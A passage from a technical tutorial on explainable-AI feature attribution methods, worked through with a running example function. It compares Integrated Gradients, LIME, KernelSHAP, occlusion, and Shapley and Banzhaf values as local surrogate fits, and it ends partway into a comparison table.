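The theorem holds if we combine the two definitions. All entries of ξ must equal one shared random number t, so that the perturbed inputs stay on the line. The loss must compare the derivatives with respect to each entry separately, evaluated at (t, t, …, t). The chain-rule argument then works and gives (7/3, 8/3).

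Comparing finished explanations could easily fail to reveal the problem. Han and colleagues found that their fitted version of Integrated Gradients very closely matched the version in the software library Captum for their life-expectancy network. But shared and independent noise give identical scores for a model without interactions between features, and this network may have been close to such a model. Its test mean squared error was 8.23 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 9.80 × 10⁻⁵ for plain linear regression.

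### Behaviour off the path

The repaired version violates the framework's validity condition, which requires the loss to be zero exactly when f and g agree at every perturbed input. Take f = x1 + x2 and g = 2x1 at the input (1, 1). Every perturbed input has the form (t, t), where both functions equal 2t. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (2, 0), so the gradient-matching loss is 2 at every point.

Han and colleagues' proof that gradient matching is valid up to a constant starts from f(x_ξ) = g(x_ξ) and differentiates both sides. That step requires the equality to hold in an open region around each perturbed input. Equality on a line gives equal derivatives only along that line. If we use just those derivatives, the condition holds again, but the loss again fixes only the sum of the scores. Dividing the output between features requires information about what happens when one feature changes without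 the others, which the outputs on the line do not contain.

The framework still covers Integrated Gradients as a limit. If we add a little independent uniform noise to each feature, the line becomes a thin tube. Smooth functions that agree throughout the tube also have equal gradients there, so the condition holds. As the tube narrows, the scores approach Integrated Gradients if the gradient of f is continuous. Vanilla Gradients is also covered as a limit, because its neighborhood shrinks to a point, and a function's output at one point does not determine its gradient.

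The scores can depend heavily on how the function behaves off the path. For example, adding 50·(x1 − x2) to the function x1 + x2 leaves the outputs on the path unchanged but changes the scores at (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (51, −49).

Something similar happens in image classifiers. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) followed the path from a black image to a photograph and found that the output hardly changed over the last 70% of it, while the gradient remained large. In that stretch, the output was sensitive almost entirely to changes in directions other than the path's, and this sensitivity can still accumulate in the scores of single pixels. The paper's method chooses a different path to reduce this effect. *IDGI* (2023) keeps the path but splits each step into a part along the gradient, where the output rises fastest, and a part it calls the noise direction. It uses only the first part.

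Whether such scores are noise depends on what the reader wants to know. In the linear example, 51 is the correct effect of x1, because setting x1 alone to zero lowers the output from 2 to −49. The objection is stronger for a photograph, where few people care about changing a single pixel alone.

### Is the path local?

Sundararajan and colleagues did not regard their method as a local approximation. They contrasted it with fits like LIME because such a fit might explore only a flat part of f. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) likewise describes the integration as a way to address the gradient's locality. Yeh and colleagues, following earlier terminology, call attributions on the slope scale local and those on the contribution scale global.

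The LFA definition of a neighborhood does not require the perturbed inputs to be close to x0. For Integrated Gradients, the neighborhood is the line segment between x0 and the baseline, and half of the perturbed inputs are closer to the baseline than to x0. The method has no setting like σ that could shorten this segment.

As a result, the surrogate can poorly predict the effect of small changes in the input. For the example function, raising x1 from 1 to 1.1 increases the output by 0.73. The gradient predicts an increase of 0.70, and the average gradient along the path predicts 0.23. Gradient × Input is local in the ordinary sense because it uses only the gradient at x0. But it multiplies that gradient by the full distance to the baseline, which extrapolates well beyond the region where the gradient is accurate, so its attributions total 15 when the output changes by 5.

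If we set the intercept of the Integrated Gradients surrogate to f(0), as Han and colleagues suggest, completeness means that the surrogate equals f at the baseline and at the input. In between, it can be far off. At the halfway point of the example, the surrogate gives 2.5 and f gives 0.625. A squared-error fit to the outputs on the same line would reduce the errors in the middle but miss both ends. It runs from −1 at the baseline to 3.5 at the input, a rise of 4.5 instead of 5. Completeness therefore depends on the gradient-matching loss as well as on the path.

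### How the baseline changes the fit

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the score into two factors, the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. A different baseline changes both. In LFA terms, the distance scales the scores and the path determines the neighborhood. The table shows Integrated Gradients for the example function at (1, 2) with four baselines.

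| Baseline | f at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 7/3 | 8/3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | 16 | −11 | 0 |

A feature that already has its baseline value always scores 0, however strongly it affects the output. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores 0. In the last row, x1 has a negative score because it is below its baseline, even though raising x1 raises the output everywhere on that path.

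For image classifiers, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image as the baseline. They advise developers to check that the model's output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores sum to approximately the model's output for the input. This check is not sufficient, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero. If that picture were the baseline, the attribution would partly describe it. They therefore also ask that the baseline carry no signal. For text, they replace each word's vector with zeros. The zero vector corresponds to no real word, but they justify it by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

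Tabular data often has no such neutral input. Captum's *Layer Attribution* documentation gives zero as the default baseline, but what zero represents depends on the preprocessing. Han and colleagues rescaled the features of their life-expectancy data to between 0 and 1, so zero represents each feature's lowest value in the data. Their baseline is therefore a country with both the lowest GDP and the lowest infant mortality.

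The average of the data is a common alternative baseline, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses it for a model of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple three-variable set of equations for chaotic flow. All three variables scored low near the centre of the system's range of states, as the formula predicts, because it multiplies by the distance from the baseline, which is small there. The paper treats an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question being asked explicit, but warns that the system may never reach an average state.

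The choice of baseline also affects benchmark results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs using DiffID, a measure on which higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a zero image, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. DiffID is only one measure, and a user who wants to compare a photograph with darkness would still need the zero image.

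Several variants change the path or the baseline. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Blur-IG, which progressively blurs the input, among the methods that modify the path. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews attempts to depend less on a single baseline, such as Expected Gradients, which averages the scores over baselines drawn from the data. In LFA, this average is the fit to a neighborhood of many lines that all end at x0. For the example function, averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives (7/6, 10/3). These scores sum to 4.5, the output at x0 minus the average output at the two baselines, so they explain the difference from an average output that neither baseline produces.

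## Random masks weighted by closeness: LIME

LIME switches features on and off separately, so its perturbed inputs include cases where one feature is present without the others. Integrated Gradients instead moves all features together along a straight path from the baseline to the input. Like C-LIME, LIME needs only the outputs of f, not its gradients.

### The algorithm

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe how the software version of LIME explains the prediction for an image:

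1. Divide the image into patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, known as superpixels. These are the interpretable features, and an image typically has 60 to 100 of them.
2. Draw random masks with one entry per patch, by flipping a fair coin for each entry.
3. For each mask, build a perturbed image in which the patches marked zero take a baseline colour. By default, this is the patch's own average colour.
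4. Run f on every perturbed image, and give each one a weight that falls with the distance D between its mask and the mask of all ones. The weight comes from the exponential kernel, exp(−D²/σ²).
5. Fit a linear function of the masks to the outputs by weighted ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty λ‖w‖² on the weights. The fitted weights are the scores of the patches.

As with Integrated Gradients, a feature close to its baseline value scores close to zero. Under the default in step 3, that includes every patch of nearly uniform colour, even one the model relies on.

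The original algorithm differs in two steps. For each mask, Ribeiro and colleagues first drew the number of features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then chose which ones. To keep the explanation short, they selected K features with the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to zero, and fitted weights for only those features by least squares.

According to its documentation, the LIME package samples each numerical feature from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data when the input is a table of numbers. By default, it divides numerical features into quartiles, and a mask entry indicates whether the sampled value falls in the same quartile as the input's. No feature is set to a baseline value, so the perturbed input x0 ⊙ ξ in the LFA framework does not describe this version.

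### Folding the kernel into the neighborhood

In LFA, the perturbed inputs come from a neighborhood and all count equally in the loss. LIME draws masks evenly and weights them afterwards. The two are equivalent, because a mask with twice the weight affects the average loss as much as a mask that is twice as likely. Dividing the weights by their total therefore turns them into the probabilities of the neighborhood:

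P(ξ) = π(ξ) / Σ π(ξ′)

where π(ξ) is the kernel weight of mask ξ and the sum runs over all masks. This is how Han and colleagues derive LIME as a case of LFA. The argument requires the even sampling of step 2, so it doesn't cover the original sampling scheme unless the probabilities include that scheme's preference for some masks.

The neighborhood has a simple form if D is the ordinary Euclidean (L2) distance between masks. D² is then the number of removed features, and the weight is a product with one factor exp(−1/σ²) for each of them. A removed feature thus has relative weight exp(−1/σ²) and a kept feature has relative weight 1, whatever happens to the other features. As Tan and colleagues show, drawing from this neighborhood means keeping each feature independently with probability

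p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

For a very wide kernel, p is ½. It rises to 0.73 at σ = 1 and approaches 1 as σ shrinks. The independence depends on squaring the distance. Han and colleagues use D instead of D² in the exponent, so with L2 distance the weight no longer splits into separate factors.

With a penalty, the equivalence holds only if we divide both the loss and λ by the average weight, which leaves the best fit unchanged. When the average weight is tiny, the penalty on the reweighted fit is very large.

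### Scores for the example function

As a function of the mask, the example is ξ1 + 4·ξ1·ξ2, which gives the outputs 0, 1, 0 and 5. We fit a linear model to it with an intercept and no penalty. The mask entries are independent, so each weight is the average output with the feature present minus the average output with it absent. The output is always 0 without x1 and averages 1 + 4p with it. Keeping x2 raises the output by 4, but only when x1 is also present, which happens with probability p. The scores are therefore (1 + 4p, 4p).

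The LFA version has no intercept, so its surrogate must equal 0 at the baseline. Solving its least-squares equations gives ((1 + 5p)/(1 + p), 4p/(1 + p)).

| Kernel | p | With intercept | Without intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0.5 | (3, 2) | (2.33, 1.33) |
| σ = 1 | 0.73 | (3.92, 2.92) | (2.69, 1.69) |
| Very narrow | → 1 | (5, 4) | (3, 2) |

Including an intercept can change the scores. For example, adding 10 to f everywhere has nothing to do with either feature. The scores stay the same with an intercept, but without one they rise at σ = 1 from (2.69, 1.69) to (8.47, 7.47). The formulas of Ribeiro and colleagues, Han and colleagues, and Tan and colleagues all omit the intercept. The software returns one, and *Explaining by Removing* (2020), which treats LIME as a regression over subsets of features, also includes it. Han and colleagues therefore prove a match with the published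 formula, while users of the software get scores computed with an intercept.

Even with an intercept, the scores need not satisfy completeness. At σ = 1 they sum to 6.85, although the output changes by 5, because the surrogate gives 4.71 at the input, where f is 5, and −2.14 at the baseline, where f is 0.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) equates LIME with other known methods at the two extremes of kernel width. A very wide kernel gives the Banzhaf value from game theory, which is a feature's average effect over all combinations of the other features. A very narrow kernel gives the occlusion scores, which are the drops in output when each feature alone is removed. The paper gives only numerical evidence for the second limit, but the proof is short for a fit with an intercept. As σ shrinks, masks that remove two or more features lose weight much faster than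 masks that remove one, so their influence vanishes. This leaves the full mask and the d masks with a single zero, where d is the number of features. A linear function with an intercept has d + 1 free parameters, so it fits the outputs for these d + 1 masks exactly. Each weight then equals the drop from removing its feature, which gives (5, 4) in the example.

Without an intercept, the surrogate has one parameter too few to match f on both the full mask and the d masks that each remove one feature. The full mask has by far the largest weight, so the fit matches f there and spreads the remaining error evenly over the other d masks. Each coefficient is then the feature's occlusion score minus a shared constant, which makes the coefficients sum to f(x0). In the example, the occlusion scores sum to 9 instead of 5. Subtracting 2 from each gives (3, 2), which happens to be the result for a very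 wide kernel with an intercept as well.

### Why a narrow kernel does not give the gradient

With Gaussian noise, the result approaches the gradient as σ shrinks, and in the example the gradient is (7, 4). LIME with a narrow kernel gives (5, 4), and no choice of σ gives (7, 4), because the perturbed inputs are the corners of a box with the baseline at one corner and x0 at the opposite one. The kernel changes how often each corner occurs but does not move it, so the corners nearest to (1, 2) stay at (0, 2) and (1, 0) however small σ is. In LIME, σ controls how many features are removed at once, and the baseline controls how far a removed feature moves.

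The behaviour of f between the corners has no effect on the scores. For example, the term 10·x1·(1 − x1) is zero when x1 is 0 or 1, so adding it to the example function leaves all four outputs unchanged, and LIME returns the same scores for every σ. But the derivative in x1 at the input falls from 7 to −3, so a small increase in x1 now lowers the output even though LIME gives x1 a positive score.

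Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) write in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* that users commonly interpret LIME's coefficients as approximate local marginal effects, meaning the effects of small changes in a feature. For a surrogate fitted to masks, that interpretation is safe only if f is close to linear between the baseline and the input.

To approach the gradient, we have to shrink the box by moving the baseline towards x0. With the baseline at (0.9, 1.9) and a very narrow kernel, the scores divided by the distance of 0.1 are (6.71, 3.90).

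### Vanishing weights and unstable explanations

Because LIME samples its masks at random, two runs on the same image can give different explanations. Tan and colleagues measured this on 100 ImageNet photographs, one from each of 100 randomly chosen classes, mainly with the network ResNet18. They explained each photograph with ten random seeds, keeping the division into patches fixed. They then compared the 20 highest-scoring patches between runs using the Jaccard index, the number of patches that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. At σ = 0.25, the index was only about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples. For an image with 60 patches, two random lists of 20 would have an index of about 0.2.

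They trace the instability to tiny weights. A mask drawn by coin flips removes about half of the patches. With 20 patches and σ = 0.25, such a mask has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Even a mask that removes a single patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and only about 2 in 100,000 draws remove at most one patch. With weights this small, the penalty, which pushes all scores towards zero, far outweighs the fit to the outputs. Consistent with this diagnosis, giving all masks equal weight made LIME more stable at small σ. Removing the penalty helped only a little, because a regression with almost no effective data is unstable even without the penalty.

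Following the LFA form, we can remedy this by drawing masks directly from the weighted neighborhood, keeping each patch with probability p, so that every sample counts fully. Tan and colleagues prove that this version needs at most a number of samples proportional to d⁵·exp(4/σ²), while their bound for ordinary LIME is proportional to d⁹·2^(8d)·exp(8/σ²). They conclude that the new version converges exponentially faster. Both bounds give sample sizes that are sufficient but may not be necessary, so comparing them does not prove that LIME needs so many more samples. At σ = 0.25, exp(4/σ²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, so neither bound explains why a few hundred samples might be enough in practice.

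The new version's measured stability also needs careful interpretation. At σ = 0.25, its Jaccard index was 0.952 with 128 samples and 0.998 with 1,024. But the formula for p gives each patch a removal probability of about one in nine million, so for an image with 60 patches, 1,024 samples would have less than a 1% chance of containing a single altered image. A fit to identical copies of one image can't rank the patches, so either the implementation departs from the formula or the high agreement has little to do with the model. At σ = 5, where about half of the patches are removed, the index was 0.493 with 128 samples and 0.661 with 1,024.

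### How local is LIME by default?

Tan and colleagues call σ = 0.25 the default for images, and the documentation confirms that width. However, the software combines it with the cosine distance, while their experiments set the distance to L2, which Ribeiro and colleagues had suggested for images. The weights are then completely different. In the software's default kernel, as Garreau and Mardaoui give it, a mask that keeps a fraction q of the patches has the weight

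exp(−(1 − √q)² / (2 · 0.25²))

For a mask that keeps half of the patches, this is about 0.5. The vanishing weights therefore result from the L2 distance and do not occur under the default settings.

The default settings have the opposite problem, because they hardly favour close images. With 60 patches, the kernel raises the average share of kept patches only from 50% to about 51%. An L2 kernel has the same effect at a σ of about 4, so the closest published measurement is the index of 0.661 at σ = 5 with 1,024 samples. This suggests that default explanations are moderately unstable.

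The penalty dominates only when the weights nearly vanish, as they did in the experiments of Tan and colleagues. Garreau and Mardaoui treat it as negligible for images, since the default λ is 1 and the 1,000 default samples have a total weight of about 500. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) similarly found that, with the default 5,000 samples for tables, ridge regression gave practically the same results as ordinary least squares.

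Their second criticism is that LIME's samples are far from the input. On ImageNet, the typical distance was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, as we would expect if half of the image turned black, since √½ is about 0.71. They also report that R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the surrogate explains, was close to zero at σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5. They attribute this to the distant samples, but a penalty strong enough to make the surrogate nearly constant would produce the same result at any distance.

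They sample locally by adding noise to x0 itself. With Gaussian noise, this is in effect C-LIME with a penalty, and it needs no baseline. R² was higher than for LIME at every σ they tried, and the Jaccard index ranged from 0.865 to 0.915 across all the widths and sample sizes they compared. When they ran LIME with six baselines, including black, white and the average colour of each patch, the index between the explanations stayed below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples.

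They also compared the two methods in two tests with ten participants each. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanations matched their own understanding of the image, and LIME averaged 2.96 out of 5 while the new method averaged 3.37. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped them see what had gone wrong, and LIME averaged 2.33 while the new method averaged 3.42. These ratings measure how convincing an explanation looks, not how well it fits the model.

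### The explanation with unlimited samples

With more and more samples, the random variation disappears and LIME's scores settle on fixed values. Garreau and Mardaoui derive these values for a fit with an intercept and no penalty, for any kernel that depends only on the number of removed patches. Let E be the average over fair coin flips, and define three numbers: α0 = E[π], α1 = E[π·ξ1] and α2 = E[π·ξ1·ξ2]. The limiting score of patch j among d patches is

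w_j = (1/c) · ( −α1·E[π·f] + s·E[π·ξ_j·f] + r·Σ_{k≠j} E[π·ξ_k·f] )

where f stands for the output at the masked image, and

c = (d − 1)·α0·α2 − d·α1² + α0·α1

s = ((d − 2)·α0·α2 − (d − 1)·α1² + α0·α1) / (α1 − α2)

r = (α1² − α0·α2) / (α1 − α2)

The last term in the score adjusts for dependence between mask entries. Under the L2 kernel the entries are independent, so α1² = α0·α2 and r is zero. The formula then reduces to the difference in average output with and without the patch, which gave (1 + 4p, 4p) above. For a very wide kernel, it becomes

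w_j = 2 · ( E[f | ξ_j = 1] − E[f] )

In the example, the four outputs average 1.5. They average 3 when x1 is present and 2.5 when x2 is present, so the scores are (3, 2), as in the table.

The formula is linear in f, so the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui also apply it to a simple detector that returns 1 if all pixels of a shape are bright and 0 otherwise. With a black baseline, if the whole shape lies within one patch, that patch scores 1 and the others score 0. If the shape extends over m patches, a wide kernel gives each of them about 1/2^(m−1), even if one contains only a small corner of the shape. With five patches, each scores about 1/16, and together they account for less than a third of the change in output. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME with 1,000 samples on a handwritten digit, the scores agreed with these predictions.

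### The link to Integrated Gradients

For a linear model, the limiting score of a patch does not depend on the kernel. It is the sum, over the pixels in the patch, of the model's coefficient times the pixel's value minus its baseline value. Garreau and Mardaoui use this to connect LIME to Integrated Gradients. They replace f with a linear approximation whose coefficients are the average gradients along the straight line from the baseline image to the input. The LIME scores of this approximation are exactly the Integrated Gradients scores summed over each patch.

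Whether the scores of f itself are similar depends on how good the approximation is. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this on 1,000 images per network by comparing the five patches with the highest scores under each method. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the Jaccard index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer that was only 35% accurate, and it fell from 0.81 to 0.71 across deeper networks. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2, 0.42 for DenseNet121 and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Random lists would have an index of about 0.05, so the methods tend to pick the same patches, but their scores differed considerably.

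Garreau and Mardaoui say the link requires smoothness, and note that it fails for random forests, where Integrated Gradients gives only zeros. But smoothness is not enough. The example function is a polynomial, and therefore smooth, yet Integrated Gradients gives (2.33, 2.67) and LIME with a very wide kernel gives (3, 2). The two methods therefore rank the features in opposite orders. They differ only on the term x1·x2², whose contribution LIME splits equally between x1 and x2, while Integrated Gradients splits it 1 to 2.

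The two methods agree exactly if f is smooth and has no interactions between patches, so that it is a sum of functions that each depend on one patch. They agree even if these functions are strongly curved, because both methods give each patch the full change in its own function from the baseline to the input. The overlap may fall for deeper networks because they combine information from many parts of the image, though curvature and sampling noise could also contribute.

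## Masks weighted by size, and one feature at a time: KernelSHAP and occlusion

KernelSHAP fits a linear function to the same masked inputs as LIME, but each mask's weight depends only on how many features it keeps. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, chose the weights so that the fit returns Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a payoff among the players who earned it together. Occlusion uses only the masks that remove a single feature.

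### The Shapley value

The players are the features, and the payoff v(S) of a set S is the output of f when the features in S keep their values and all others take their baseline values. The marginal contribution of feature i to S is the change v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which usually depends on S. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of this change over all the orders in which we could switch the features on, where S is the set of features switched on before i.

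For the example function, the contributions are (1, 4) if x1 comes first and (5, 0) if x2 does, and their average is (3, 2). The Shapley value thus gives each feature half of the 4 units that require both features.

With M features, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The first factor is the share of the M! orders in which exactly the features of S come before i. In every order the contributions add up to the full change in output, so the Shapley value satisfies completeness.

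Lundberg and Lee argue for the Shapley value from three conditions. The first, local accuracy, amounts to completeness when the intercept of the surrogate equals f at the baseline. Missingness requires a score of zero for features that are absent from the input. Consistency requires that a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature's marginal contributions all stay the same or grow. They state that only the Shapley value meets all three, but switching the features on in a single fixed order and scoring each by the change in f also meets them, and gives (1, 4) for the example function. Excluding fixed orders takes a fourth condition, equal scores for interchangeable features, which Lundberg and Lee considered redundant.

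Their SHAP values also use a different payoff, the average output given the known features. This average is hard to compute, so they approximate it by assuming that the features are independent and, if necessary, that f is linear. With both assumptions, they can replace each missing feature with a single reference value. The LFA version of KernelSHAP uses a single baseline. Sarpong and Commey treat that choice as a separate definition of the payoff, which generally gives different scores.

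### The kernel and why it works

Lundberg and Lee give a mask that keeps k of the M features the weight

π(k) = (M − 1) / ( C(M, k) · k · (M − k) )

where C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep k features. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature has weight 1/10, a mask that keeps five has weight 1/700, and a mask that keeps nine has weight 1/10 again. The kernel therefore favours masks near the baseline as much as masks near the input, whereas LIME's kernel favours only the latter.

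To see why these weights return the Shapley value, suppose that the scores have to sum to the full change in output. We can then raise the score of feature i and lower that of feature j by the same amount without changing the sum. Doing so affects the surrogate only at masks that keep exactly one of the two features. At the minimum, the derivative of the weighted squared error in this direction is zero, which gives

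φᵢ − φⱼ = Σ_T π(|T| + 1) · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) ] / Σ_T π(|T| + 1)

where T runs over the sets that contain neither feature. Subtracting the Shapley formulas for i and j gives a weighted average of the same differences, with weights

|T|! (M − |T| − 2)! / (M − 1)!

The kernel equals these weights multiplied by (M − 1)/M, a factor that cancels. The fitted scores and the Shapley values therefore have the same difference between any two features. They also have the same sum, so they are equal.

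For the example function, T can only be the empty set, so φ1 − φ2 = v({1}) − v({2}) = 1. The scores sum to 5, so they are (3, 2).

The result predates its use in machine learning. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, credit it to work by Charnes and colleagues from the 1980s. Lundberg and Lee say in a footnote that they discovered the parallel with this earlier work while preparing their paper.

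### The two infinite weights

The Shapley kernel's denominator is zero at k = 0 and k = M, so the empty mask and the full mask have infinite weight. These weights enforce the fixed sum that we assumed in the proof. With LIME, we could divide the weights by their total to obtain a neighborhood. Here the total is infinite, so the Shapley kernel can't be normalised into a probability distribution.

Replacing infinity with a large finite number C allows the weights to be normalised, but as C grows, the empty and full masks each approach probability ½ and all other masks approach 0. In the limit, the linear approximation only has to fit the example function's outputs of 0 and 5, and any two scores that sum to 5 fit them perfectly. Integrated Gradients had the same problem with a single scaling factor.

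Lundberg and Lee treat the infinite weights as two exact constraints instead:

- the intercept equals f at the baseline
- the scores sum to f at the input minus f at the baseline

The other masks have finite weights, which can be normalised. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) and *FastSHAP* (2021) both write the problem this way. In LFA terms, the neighborhood contains only masks that keep at least one feature and remove at least one. The constraints restrict the surrogate class to linear functions that equal f at the baseline and at the input.

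Both parts are necessary. For the example function, this neighborhood contains the masks 10 and 01, each with probability ½, and f(10) = 1 and f(01) = 0. Without the constraints or an intercept, the best scores are (1, 0), which leave out the 4 units that f gains only when both features are present. Requiring the scores to sum to 5 raises each by 2 and gives (3, 2).

Han and colleagues include neither constraint in their derivation. They draw masks from what they call an unnormalised Shapley kernel and fit a surrogate w·ξ, which has no intercept. When f is 0 at the baseline, we can still get the result by letting C grow large, because the weight on the full mask then forces the scores to sum to 5.

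As with LIME, adding 10 to f everywhere distorts the scores if the surrogate has no intercept. The outputs for masks 00, 10, 01 and 11 become 10, 11, 10 and 15. At the empty mask, w·ξ is 0 for any w, so the error is always 10. If that mask has infinite weight, every surrogate has infinite loss and there is no best fit. If the weight is a large finite C, the empty mask adds the same amount to every surrogate's loss, while the full mask pushes the sum of the scores toward 15. The scores approach (8, 7) as C grows. With the intercept set to 10, they stay at (3, 2). In general, leaving out the intercept adds f(baseline)/M to every score.

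Software can use the constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting, as Lundberg and Lee suggest. *shapr* (2025), which describes a package for R and Python, notes that a constant C, such as 10⁶, can replace the infinite weights. This works because the fit has an intercept and C is finite.

### Sampling the masks

An image with 60 patches has about 10¹⁸ masks, so KernelSHAP usually fits its linear model to a random sample of them. *The Explanation Game* (2019) describes drawing masks in proportion to the kernel and then weighting them equally. The same step turns LIME's kernel into a neighborhood. With ten features, about 39% of masks drawn this way keep or remove exactly one feature, compared with 2% of masks drawn by coin flips.

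Lundberg and Lee tested KernelSHAP on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used only 3 of 100. It needed fewer model evaluations than averaging over randomly sampled feature orders, especially with a penalty that favours few nonzero scores. LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values.

It is unclear whether KernelSHAP's scores are unbiased, meaning correct on average, with a finite sample. Covert and Lee proved only that the scores converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows. They also built a provably unbiased version and ran both versions 250 times on one prediction from a census income dataset. Random variation accounted for almost all of the error in both, and the original varied less, so they recommend the original. Pairing each mask with its complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes, reduced the variation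 further.

### Equal weights and the Banzhaf value

If the intercept is free and all masks have equal weight, as in LIME with a very wide kernel, least squares returns the Banzhaf value, which is the plain average of a feature's marginal contributions. In game theory, this result first appeared in Hammer and Holzman's *Approximations of Pseudo-Boolean Functions; Applications to Game Theory* (1992). They note that research on switching circuits in the 1960s had already produced an essentially equivalent result.

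The proof starts with the free intercept, which makes the errors of the fit average to zero over all masks. Fitting the weight of feature i also makes them average to zero over the masks that keep i, and so over the masks that remove it. The surrogate therefore has the same average as f on each half. Its weight for feature i is the difference between the two averages, which is the average marginal contribution of i.

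With two features, each feature can join only two sets, the empty set and the set containing the other feature. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both weight these sets equally, so the Banzhaf value of the example function is also (3, 2).

With three features, the Banzhaf and Shapley values can differ. For example, if f(x1, x2, x3) = x1·x2·x3 is evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, x1 contributes 1 when x2 and x3 are both present and 0 otherwise. Only one of the four subsets of {x2, x3} contains both, so the Banzhaf value of x1 is 1/4. In a random order, x1 comes last with probability 1/3, so its Shapley value is 1/3. By symmetry, the three Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 and the three Shapley values sum to 1, which is the full change in output.

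The Shapley value gives every set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value gives every set the same weight. With many features, most sets contain about half of them, so the Banzhaf value mainly measures a feature's effect when about half of the other features are masked.

The choice between Shapley and Banzhaf values can change how features rank when there are four or more. For x1·x2·x3 + 0.3·x4 at (1, 1, 1, 1), the Shapley value gives 1/3 to each of the first three features and 0.3 to x4, which ranks x4 last. The Banzhaf value gives the first three 1/4 each and x4 0.3, which ranks x4 first.

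Hammer and Holzman show that adding the two constraints to an equally weighted fit changes every Banzhaf value by the same amount, just enough to correct the sum. The resulting scores are not the Shapley values. For x1·x2·x3 with an unused fourth feature, they are 5/16 for each of the first three features and 1/16 for the fourth, even though the fourth has no effect on f. Hammer and Holzman regard this as a serious drawback. The Shapley kernel gives the unused feature 0.

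Marichal and Mathonet extend the Banzhaf value to masks that keep each feature independently with probability p. For the example function, this gives (1 + 4p, 4p), the same scores as LIME with an intercept. Averaging these scores over all p between 0 and 1 gives (3, 2), the Shapley value. The average equals the Shapley value for any function of the masks.

Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with people's judgments. In one task, 30 participants divided a sickness score between fever and cough. The score was 5 with either symptom alone but only 2 with both, and the patient had both. In another, 52 participants divided a $5 profit among three men who had given 5, 4 and 0 correct answers. The profit depended only on the best result. The participants' answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT, a method that passes scores backwards through a neural network. But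 these results can't support Shapley values over Banzhaf values, because only two inputs matter in each task and the two methods give the same values: (1, 1) for the symptoms and (3, 2, 0) for the men. Asking people to divide a total also favours scores that satisfy completeness.

### Occlusion

Occlusion scores each feature by the drop in output when it alone is removed, which gives (5, 4) for the example function.

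Yeh and colleagues obtain both occlusion and Shapley values by minimising their infidelity measure, but Han and colleagues derive occlusion within LFA. They let ξ be a random vector with a single one, which marks the feature to remove. The quantity to fit is

Δf = f(x0) − f(x0 ⊙ (1 − ξ))

and the surrogate is w·ξ. When ξ marks feature i, the surrogate equals wᵢ, so the expected squared-error loss is

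L(w) = (1/M) Σᵢ (Δfᵢ − wᵢ)²

Setting every wᵢ to Δfᵢ makes the loss zero, and these weights are the occlusion scores.

The target is thus a difference between two outputs, although the framework defines g as an approximation of f itself. Han and colleagues' table matching methods to neighborhoods omits this difference. The entry lists squared-error loss and perturbed inputs x0 ⊙ ξ, where ξ contains a single 1. Taken literally, it keeps one feature and removes all the others. For the example function, this gives (1, 0), the outputs with each feature alone.

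We can avoid the special target by requiring the surrogate to equal f at the input and fitting it to the outputs with one feature removed. For the example function, this gives the surrogate −4 + 5ξ1 + 4ξ2, where ξ is now an ordinary mask. It matches f for the full mask and for both single removals, but at the baseline it gives −4, while f is 0.

In either form, there are M perturbations and M weights, and each weight can be set to fit its own perturbation. The fit is therefore exact for any f, so its zero loss doesn't show whether f is linear. KernelSHAP's loss is more informative because it is zero only if the features don't interact at any mask. For the example function, the scores (3, 2) miss f by 2 at each of the masks 10 and 01, for a loss of 4.

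Held-out perturbations, which Han and colleagues recommend for LFA in general, can't test the occlusion scores either, because if we leave out the removal of feature i, nothing in the remaining data determines wᵢ. A test has to use masks outside the neighborhood, such as one that removes both features of the example function. The occlusion scores predict that the output will then drop by 9, but it drops by 5.

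The next table compares occlusion with the two averages. The majority function is 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Function and input | Change in output | Shapley | Banzhaf | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example function at (1, 2) | 5 | (3, 2) | (3, 2) | (5, 4) |
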